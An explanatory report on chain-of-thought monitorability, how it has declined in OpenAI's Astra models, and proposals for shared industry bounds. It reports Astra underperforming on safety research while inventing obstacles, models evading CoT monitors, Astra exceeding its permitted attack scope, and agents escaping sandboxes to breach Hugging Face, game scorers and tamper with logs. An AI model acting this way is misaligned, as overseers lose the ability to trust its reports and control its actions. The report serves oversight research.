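# Shared bounds on monitorability as a coordination problem between AI developers

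## What monitorability is and where the idea of a shared bound came from

The most capable AI models of 2026 are reasoning models, which write text for themselves, sometimes many pages, before they answer or act on a hard task. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or CoT. Most of it is in ordinary language, so developers can check it for signs that the model is cheating on a test, sabotaging code or obeying instructions planted by an outsider. Developers can read it themselves, but more often they have a second AI system do it. The reader, human or AI, is called a monitor. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does.

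That reliability has been falling, and maintaining it makes models more expensive, slower or less capable, a drawback known as the monitorability tax. A company that accepts the tax may fall behind one that doesn't. Some researchers at the companies concerned have therefore proposed a shared bound, which is a limit several developers agree to on how much monitorability any of them may give up or on the practices that reduce it.

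### How a transformer computes, and why it has to write

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Current frontier models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each layer adjusts every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the last list to choose the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and makes another pass.

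A transformer can do many computations in parallel within one pass, but the number of steps it can do one after another depends on its number of layers. Some problems need more steps than that. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some large fixed number, and repeating this with each new remainder a thousand times. Nobody knows a general way to skip ahead, so the squarings have to be done in order. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from there and use all the layers again.

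*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves up the layers and forward to later tokens. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only through a token the model has written, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the text somewhere. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that logic circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can handle. If the same transformer writes *T* steps, and its internal lists of numbers grow slowly with the length of the input, it can solve anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. In experiments,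 writing out steps sharply raised accuracy on repeated squaring and other tasks that are hard to do in parallel, most of all for models with few layers. The theorem applies to idealised models and growing inputs, so it does not establish how much a particular 100-layer model can compute without writing anything.

So on hard enough tasks a transformer has to write something. The claim that people can read what it writes is separate and weaker. Korbak and colleagues think it holds "by default", because training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, but they allow that a model could start using tokens with private meanings. Korbak (2025) called the field lucky in a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

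The text can also be candid, because training that rewards only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives this as the idea behind the company's rule against supervising the reasoning process. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

How far an overseer can rely on a model's written reasoning depends partly on why the model writes it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. On easy tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning without needing to. A monitor can catch problems in that reasoning, but the habit may disappear when training changes. Necessity is more reliable, but it covers only harms that require extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage and self-exfiltration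 (a model copying itself out of its developer's control) probably require it, and they leave open whether harmful actions in general do.

Even when a task requires a model to write, it may not require the model to write anything incriminating. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a long commentary on the forum LessWrong, compares the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook but can still use it for train times and the price of eggs.

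### What monitorability is, and what it is easily confused with

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is acting harmfully. This depends on both what the model puts into the text and what the monitor can get out of it. In the paper's example, a model that faithfully sets everything out in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French.

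A monitorability score depends on the model, the monitor and the property being monitored. A developer can raise its score by building a better monitor without changing the model, and two developers who use different monitors are not measuring quite the same thing. This makes it harder to write a common limit.

Legibility is narrower than monitorability: it is whether a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores it separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A trace in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and still get full marks for coverage.

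Faithfulness is a match between a model's written reasoning and the computation that produced its answer. It is hard to establish because that takes evidence about the model's internals, but an overseer often doesn't need complete faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that works through a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, so it is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows basic multiplication can still follow it.

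Alignment concerns the model's own aims and conduct. Pachocki defines it briefly as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. A model's alignment doesn't determine how easy it is to monitor. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that Astra, the flagship model the company released in September 2026, could evade its CoT monitors under adversarial conditions, yet is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. But as *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points out, OpenAI got some of its evidence of Astra's good conduct by reading Astra's CoT, so a loss of monitorability also weakens the case that the model is aligned.

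One case shows that these properties do not always occur together. OpenAI's researchers noticed that on safety research tasks Astra was adding needless prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They built matched coding tasks that differed only in framing. Astra completed about 16 percent of the hidden rubric items when the tasks were framed as capabilities research and about 10 percent when they were framed as safety research. OpenAI's misalignment monitors had a CoT to read, but in most of the original sessions it contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour, according to the company's account, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It is unclear whether the model was misaligned, and a trace containing the decision would have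 done much to settle that. Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious and avoids refusing openly.

Monitoring can also fail when the monitor has all the relevant information. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses by other AI models. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury matched the human label exactly 42 percent of the time, while always giving the most common label would have scored 53 percent. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a claim of a buffer overflow that could not happen. The jury was looking for mistakes rather than sabotage, so these figures don't apply to detecting sabotage, but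 they are still a reason not to assume that a monitor will detect problems just because it can read the trace.

### Reasoning without text

The case for CoT monitoring rests on models having to write in order to reason at length, which latent reasoning makes unnecessary. Normally, a model sends only a written token back to the bottom of its stack of layers. A model with latent reasoning sends back its internal list of numbers instead and keeps computing, without producing anything readable in between. People often call this neuralese, a word that Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, traces to a 2017 study in which Jacob Andreas and colleagues examined how two AI agents could communicate in their own numerical representations.

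Recurrent depth is a limited form of the same thing. In Astral Codex Ten's example, data pass through a four-layer model in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so four layers do eight layers' worth of processing. The model then writes a token as usual. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

For a monitor, looping has much the same effect as adding layers to an ordinary transformer, because the model does more computation between one readable token and the next. The usual measure of this is opaque serial depth, from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Developers have been adding layers for years with little objection, and a couple of loops are not obviously worse. But a developer can add loops without adding parameters, and there is no natural stopping point. A model that could loop without limit would have little need for a chain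 of thought.

### From measurement to a shared bound

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed latent reasoning among the threats to monitorability. Their paper has 41 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and people from the UK AI Security Institute, universities and safety nonprofits. They wrote as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. They asked frontier developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), and weigh those results in decisions about training and deployment. For example, a developer that saw monitorability drop during training might go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

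The paper set no limit on the loss of monitorability and left each developer to weigh such losses against the benefits. A developer could follow every recommendation and still decide that some loss was justified. Korbak and colleagues suggested that training directly on the reasoning steps might be justified, for example, if it greatly improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. They also cautioned that firm commitments to preserve CoT in its present form could get in the way of better safety methods.

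Some of what they asked for has happened. In April 2026 OpenAI released part of its evaluation suite, partly so that other developers could report results on the same tests. But developers still lack a common measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on legibility but define and measure it differently.

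Talk of a limit started in early September 2026, around the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes immediate panic among safety researchers. According to Fortune (2026), several experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

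Pachocki replied on X the next day, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He added that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) noted that he had co-written the 2025 paper. The race he feared could start even if the reporting was wrong, because rivals who believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning might give it up too.

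OpenAI's own tests showed a substantial fall in Astra's monitorability, which the company attributes to greater capability rather than the architecture. In this context, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that develop better AI systems), proposed a shared limit. He wrote on X, in a post also quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, that it is in "everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability" to avoid races to the bottom. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reproduces his reasoning. He argues that no developer has removed misalignment completely, and that the damage a fixed amount of leftover misalignment can do grows with the model's capabilities. He concludes that monitoring and control will soon become a bottleneck for any responsible developer, and that nobody should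 want very capable models that can cause severe harm undetected. He called agreeing on the terms "a non-trivial problem" and thought there might be little time to resolve the uncertainties before developers had to act.

Others made related calls in the same few days. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wanted frontier developers to commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale. Jasmine Wang, another author of the 2025 paper, asked for a multi-lab commitment against neuralese. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to get an industry-wide standard set up and stressed that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. OpenAI stated in Astra's system card that it will not tolerate loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds another way to show that a model's alignment carries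 over to new situations. It did not put a number on the limit, so rivals can hardly match it.

Not everyone at OpenAI thought this was the right thing to coordinate on. Joshua Achiam argued that readable CoT was always too fragile to be a long-term safeguard, and that organising the whole industry around something so brittle was about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is no reason to break a useful tool early when nothing can replace it. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon expects CoT to stop revealing models' reasoning at some point, and thinks developers should preserve monitorability by whatever method works. Achiam's objection is strong against a promise to keep CoT readable permanently, but weaker against a promise to stay able to detect misbehaviour by some means.

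### Outcomes and practices

Carroll wrote of agreeing on acceptable "outcomes and practices", and rules about outcomes work quite differently from rules about practices. An outcome bound sets a limit on a measured result. For example, developers might agree that a specified monitor must catch at least a certain share of the misbehaviour in a specified set of tests (its recall). Each developer could choose how to meet the bound, and could replace CoT monitoring if something better became available.

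A practice bound restricts what developers do. It might cap the number of loops a model may run between written tokens, or forbid training that rewards a chain of thought for looking harmless. Korbak and Wang asked for commitments of this type. *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, does not propose a bound, but it would supply much of the information a bound would require. Under the proposal, companies would share facts about the architecture of their near-frontier models, including prototypes they use only internally. A model is near-frontier if it is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

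The choice between a cap on recurrence and a minimum detection rate could have mattered a good deal for Astra. If OpenAI is right that the decline came mainly from capability, a cap might have let the model through with its monitorability just as low, while a minimum detection rate could have caught the problem. But a detection rate is only as reliable as the tests and monitor used to measure it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Loops are easier to count, at least for someone with access to the model's design, but a developer can stay under the cap and still lose monitorability through another technique that nobody thought to restrict.

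## How readable recent models' reasoning is, and why it has declined

In March 2026 the published evidence on monitorability was fairly reassuring, because researchers from OpenAI and three universities had found that most of the models they tested could barely shape their chains of thought deliberately. Six months later OpenAI released a model that could do so more often than not, at least over short stretches of reasoning. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to greater intelligence, while others suspect the architecture, the training or the data. The cause matters for an agreement because developers can promise to avoid a particular technique far more easily than they can promise not to build smarter models.

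### The picture before Astra

The March study measured CoT controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on instruction while still doing the task. Its test suite, CoT-Control, takes problems from established benchmarks in science, general knowledge and software engineering and adds an instruction about the chain of thought. For example, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning, or reason only in lowercase letters. The constraints are harmless, but a model that can't avoid using a particular word would probably also struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

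According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the rate at which models followed instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10 percent. The same models followed instructions about their final output 37.8 to 69.3 percent of the time, so the difficulty was specific to reasoning. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noted the mistake in its chain of thought, and then used it four more times.

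The researchers also found that larger open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) had more control than smaller ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, cut controllability by more than a factor of ten when the rewards came from automatically checkable answers. Longer reasoning and harder tasks also lowered it. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score by at most four percentage points.

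This was encouraging because developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, which the study suggested made deliberate concealment harder. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI reported the measure, controlled 0.3 percent of its 10,000-character chains of thought, hardly more than GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.2 percent. But the researchers did not know why the scores were so low. As The Decoder notes, they had not tried to raise the scores by training, and they warned that a model with little control over its reasoning could still be hard to monitor for other reasons.

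### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Part of the evidence comes from rerunning CoT-Control on three sets of exam-style questions whose results OpenAI had found to track the full suite closely. OpenAI compared models at matched chain-of-thought lengths because longer chains are harder to control. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction.

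OpenAI prints some of the traces. When GPT-5.5 was told to alternate capital and small letters, it spent much of its reasoning on how, or whether, to comply, and in the end did not. Astra alternated them from the first word of its derivation. In another case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was political trivia. Its trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was right. A perfectly readable trace can therefore have nothing to do with the answer, but trivia needs little reasoning, so this example doesn't show that Astra can do hard reasoning while writing about something else.

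Comparing Astra and Sol at matched lengths probably understates the practical difference between them. Astra tends to write less than Sol on the same task, so more of its work falls in the range of lengths where control is easy.

Controllability is only a warning sign, so OpenAI also measured monitorability more directly with the evaluation suite from Guan and colleagues. In these tests, a second model reads a record of what the first one did and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint planted in the prompt changed the first model's answer, or whether the first model was trying to game the scoring of a coding task. The monitor, Sol, saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or the full record. The tests did not encourage Astra to hide anything.

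The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it could read only the chain of thought, and it also did worse when it could read the full record. Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought-only comparison came from how little Astra wrote. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, the gap mostly disappeared in several test environments. It remained in two, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. There, Astra's answers shifted with OpenAI's changes to the prompt, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of them.

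Wording made a difference too. On the coding tasks, Astra often described workarounds as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol described them more plainly as ways of getting round a constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording mildly euphemistic and does not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Comparing models at matched lengths helps diagnose the problem, but a monitor has to work with whatever reasoning the model produces. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model thinks, Astra wrote substantially less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. A developer could therefore truthfully report that monitorability mostly recovers in long chains of thought, even though the ones its monitor reads are short.

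Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement is real, since Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often in two environments. In the coding environment, though, OpenAI attributes the gain to the monitor having flagged runs in which Sol did nothing wrong.

OpenAI also tested Astra under instructions to avoid detection, and Astra succeeded more often than Sol. OpenAI found that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model deliberately underperformed in secret.

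### What still works

A monitor is much harder to evade when it has access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor built for the tests and given the full record missed almost nothing. The company's everyday monitoring system did less well at assigning top priority to what it found, and only top-priority alerts page the security team.

Astra also seems unable to hide reasoning that it needs to write out. OpenAI had it secretly solve mathematics problems during software tasks, choosing problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to the full record always detected this. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. However, the test favoured the monitor, because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas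 a monitor in ordinary use isn't told what to look for.

A model's actions alone are often enough to expose a highly destructive act. They are least useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that isn't good enough. This problem stopped being purely hypothetical from September, when Astra did weaker work on tasks framed as safety research than on tasks framed differently. Sol had not shown the same pattern. thezvi reports that the chains of thought contained some signs of it, but usually nothing stronger than a brief ethical doubt. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap between the two framings by half.

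### The UK tests and the other developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before release, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. One test measured no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing any reasoning. AISI used competition mathematics and expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time. The horizon rose more than eightfold in one generation, from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra.

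AISI warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems or their solutions, which could have inflated this estimate. The direction of the result is easier to trust than its size, because OpenAI saw the same effect in its own tests. Those included tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't move its working into a tool or the text of its answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer a mode with reasoning switched off, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the measurement.

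AISI also found that Astra obeyed constraints on its chain of thought in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. These figures are well above OpenAI's, but both sets rank Astra above Sol and show less control over longer reasoning. Astra's prose was more compressed than Sol's. AISI could generally follow it but found more phrases with no clear meaning, and expected context to explain only some of them. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task, where agents do most of their work.

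Outside users of OpenAI's models normally see summaries of the reasoning, not the raw text. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing, so an outsider relying on them could miss most of the reasoning even if the raw text were perfectly clear.

AISI ran out of time to finish its agentic monitorability tests, in which a model takes many actions with tools. The results it did obtain come from tests of short, self-contained problems, which leaves a considerable gap. AISI concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it does so or about its overall monitorability.

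AISI's separate tests of Astra's conduct show how much investigators can still learn from the trace. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a set of runs chosen as likely to produce this behaviour, Astra discussed the scope in every chain of thought and still often went beyond it. Without the reasoning, investigators would have found it much harder to tell whether Astra had misunderstood its limits or had considered them and carried on.

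Two other leading developers have reported problems, in far less public detail. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models, the company's most powerful. In published comparisons of Claude models, Mythos-class models usually have more control over their chains of thought than the smaller Opus-class models. But the difference is not dramatic, and under one standard prompt the early Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1.

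According to the same report, Google DeepMind calls the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but says its chain of thought remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Argon may well be easier to monitor than Astra, but nobody can tell from statements like these, because they come from different tests and monitors.

The decline continued in a later OpenAI model. According to the company's summary for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage and escape.

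### The case that capability is to blame

OpenAI's main explanation for Astra is that a more intelligent model needs to write less and has more control over what it writes. Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company believed a jump in intelligence caused the drop. His evidence was that controllability and capability without a chain of thought had risen together across a few generations of models.

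Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. This blurs the line between text that training may reward and text that OpenAI wants training to leave alone.

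OpenAI's broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data. It uses a model's capability without a chain of thought and its controllability as stand-ins for monitorability. Better base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, reason better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. The researchers call both stand-ins imperfect but conclude that scaling towards more intelligent systems will make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

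The study judges base models by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. That month, OpenAI took the unusual step of publishing its internal figures, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes. The figures are the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp jumps in cybersecurity and mathematics, and at around 0.76 models began regularly solving long-standing open mathematical problems.

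Those differences look small. If the figures are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, GPT-4 about 40 percent, and a model at 0.76 about 47 percent. Developers pretrain models to get improvements of this kind. If these improvements also raise no-CoT capability, ordinary progress causes some loss of monitorability without any developer doing anything unusual.

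The perplexity data fit OpenAI's explanation, but they don't show how much of Astra's decline it accounts for. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so a correlation between two measures across a few generations cannot isolate intelligence as the cause. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability in the March study, but Astra's controllability increased during that training, which OpenAI says had not happened with previous models. General capability had been rising for years without such an increase, so either models have crossed some threshold or OpenAI changed something. OpenAI was still investigating in September.

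### Recurrent depth, and what OpenAI has confirmed

The first suspected cause was recurrent depth, or looping. This is plausible because looping should raise no-CoT capability, and AISI measured a large rise in it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote, after the first press report and before the system card, that looping "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was mostly worried about what would happen if developers scaled the technique up, and he thought Astra probably still relied on its chain of thought, though to a lesser extent.

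Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had called the original report very bad if true, and afterwards described the change as apparently a minor increase. But comparing Astra with Sol is the most useful way to explain the decline, and Pachocki's range covers OpenAI's frontier models generally, so it doesn't show how much those two differ in depth.

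In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not drive the increase in *controllability*, but it makes no equally direct statement about no-CoT capability, where looping should matter most. Korbak's post went further and ruled out architecture as the cause of the drop in monitorability as a whole. The November finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought doesn't contradict him, since the changes in Astra may have been too small to matter, but it does make the missing details more important.

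OpenAI has come close to confirming the reports about Astra's architecture. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details later. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, in an edition covering developments through October, still described the looped transformer as "not categorically confirmed" by OpenAI. The company has denied that Astra reasons in neuralese. It has not confirmed a report, relayed by TNW, that it may have deliberately limited the visibility of Astra's outputs to improve the model's capabilities.

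### Training pressure and training data

A developer can also damage monitorability by accident. If training rewards or penalises the text of the reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had unintentionally applied such pressure to its models' chains of thought. Claude models had for some time shown much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and outside commentators have suggested that the accident is part of the reason, though nobody has publicly demonstrated the connection.

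OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra came under no significant direct pressure of this kind, but that doesn't rule out indirect pressure. Pachocki's point about supervised messages and tool calls describes an indirect route to the same result, since habits a model learns in text that graders see could carry over to text they don't see. The growth in controllability during reinforcement learning fits this idea. The lasting gap on destructive actions, where candid reasoning would look worst, fits it more loosely. But both could also appear if the model was simply becoming more capable during the same training.

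The remaining possible cause is the training data. Researchers have been writing about CoT monitoring for more than a year, and newer models have probably trained on some of that writing. Some outside commentators think a model could learn from it that developers read its reasoning and what they look for. This is possible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The November finding that model-generated data can raise controllability shows that data matter, but such data differ from articles about monitoring. To test the idea properly, a developer would have to train comparable models with and without the articles.

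OpenAI's preferred explanation, greater capability, is convenient for the company because it means the design choices that drew criticism are not to blame. It is also the bleakest of the four, since a developer can address the others by reversing a design choice, fixing a grader or filtering its data. The cause is most likely a mixture. Capability surely contributes, given the results on perplexity, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown that would rule out a large contribution from other causes.

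### What each cause would mean for an agreement

If looping caused much of the decline in readability, developers could limit it with a practice bound. A cap on looping would be worth having even if Astra itself turned out to be harmless, because the next model might loop far more. A rule could also forbid grading the chain of thought, but the indirect pressure that Pachocki describes would be harder to address. Developers have good reasons to supervise what their models say to customers and do with tools, so a rule would have to separate reasoning from communication at a time when models are mixing the two. Rules on training data would need better evidence that the data affect readability.

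None of these rules would stop a decline caused by greater capability, since every developer could comply and still train a better base model. To stop such a decline, signatories would need an outcome bound or a limit on capability itself.

Pachocki proposed something close to the latter when he released the perplexity figures. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, using a metric they can all track, and to pass it only after reaching a concrete milestone in safety monitoring. Perplexity is attractive because a developer can measure it before the later training that turns a base model into a product. But Hindustan Times points out that scores may not be comparable between companies that use different data and tokenization, and that the metric may miss large gains from later training. The second problem is serious for monitorability because OpenAI's own research links controllability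 to reinforcement learning, most of which happens after developers measure the base model's perplexity. Two developers could therefore stop at the same score and have models that differ greatly in how well they control what a monitor reads.

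## Why developers acting alone may let monitorability fall

Even if models are becoming harder to monitor mainly because they are getting smarter, a developer can still spend money or give up performance to slow the decline. A shared bound is meant to address the worry that each developer, deciding alone, will do less than all of them would want. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that everyone might benefit if developers stuck to monitorable architectures, but that any one developer might abandon them for fear of falling behind competitors.

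The argument has four premises, all open to dispute: readable reasoning is worth keeping; keeping it has disadvantages; those disadvantages fall on the developer that keeps it, while much of the benefit goes to others; and no developer can be sure that its rivals are accepting them too.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The most prominent evidence that readable reasoning is worth keeping comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can build a working attack on vulnerable software. The agents worked in separate, closed sandboxes with no direct access to the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

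The agents found a way out through Artifactory, an internal server for software packages. On 12 May one of them posted a message there asking for a file missing from its test. By 26 May agents were using the server as a relay to outside websites, and a month later they exploited a flaw to get administrator access. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board.

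The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on a test by finding solutions online. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents were involved in the week from 7 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

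OpenAI already had CoT monitors at the time, but it had mostly applied them to internal coding work, not to research workloads like this one. In its report, OpenAI claims that the monitoring system it had by August "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* says more cautiously that this would likely have happened.

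The caution is reasonable because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what it had missed. The system also reads both the agents' reasoning and their tool use, so the claim doesn't show how much the reasoning would have contributed. OpenAI's other checks suggest that actions alone would have revealed a lot. In preliminary experiments with auto-review, a product feature in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

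An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted the company on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

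Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, is more sceptical. He thinks CoT monitoring offers "little practical protection", because finding misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 runs in a million involve serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It would raise 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

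Developers can reduce this problem by checking in stages. OpenAI runs cheap detectors on the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. Guan and colleagues report that false alarms from deception monitors had not been a big bottleneck on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, though they call this anecdotal. Küsters is right that a good detection rate in a test doesn't guarantee a working alarm system, but it seems developers can narrow that gap with money and engineering.

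The incident is a stronger argument for reading the reasoning afterwards. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs and found that several kinds of misbehaviour had become more common or more serious during training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this behaviour. The models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders.

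Greenblatt has said that he and his fellow investigators relied heavily on the chain of thought. He worries that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could fake their tool calls and invent a false account of what they did, with nothing in the text to contradict it. OpenAI says none of the tampering it found changed the logs its monitors see. Still, if agents are trying to falsify the record of their actions, investigators will want a second record to compare it with.

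### Doubts about preserving it

Achiam objects that readable reasoning is too brittle for a whole industry to organise around. He calls past efforts to protect it worthwhile, but he doesn't want anyone to take lasting reassurance from it, and he thinks the work of making models legible should go far beyond the chain of thought. Some evidence supports his worry about overreliance. Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, but says in the same essay that the company's ability to rely on it is diminishing.

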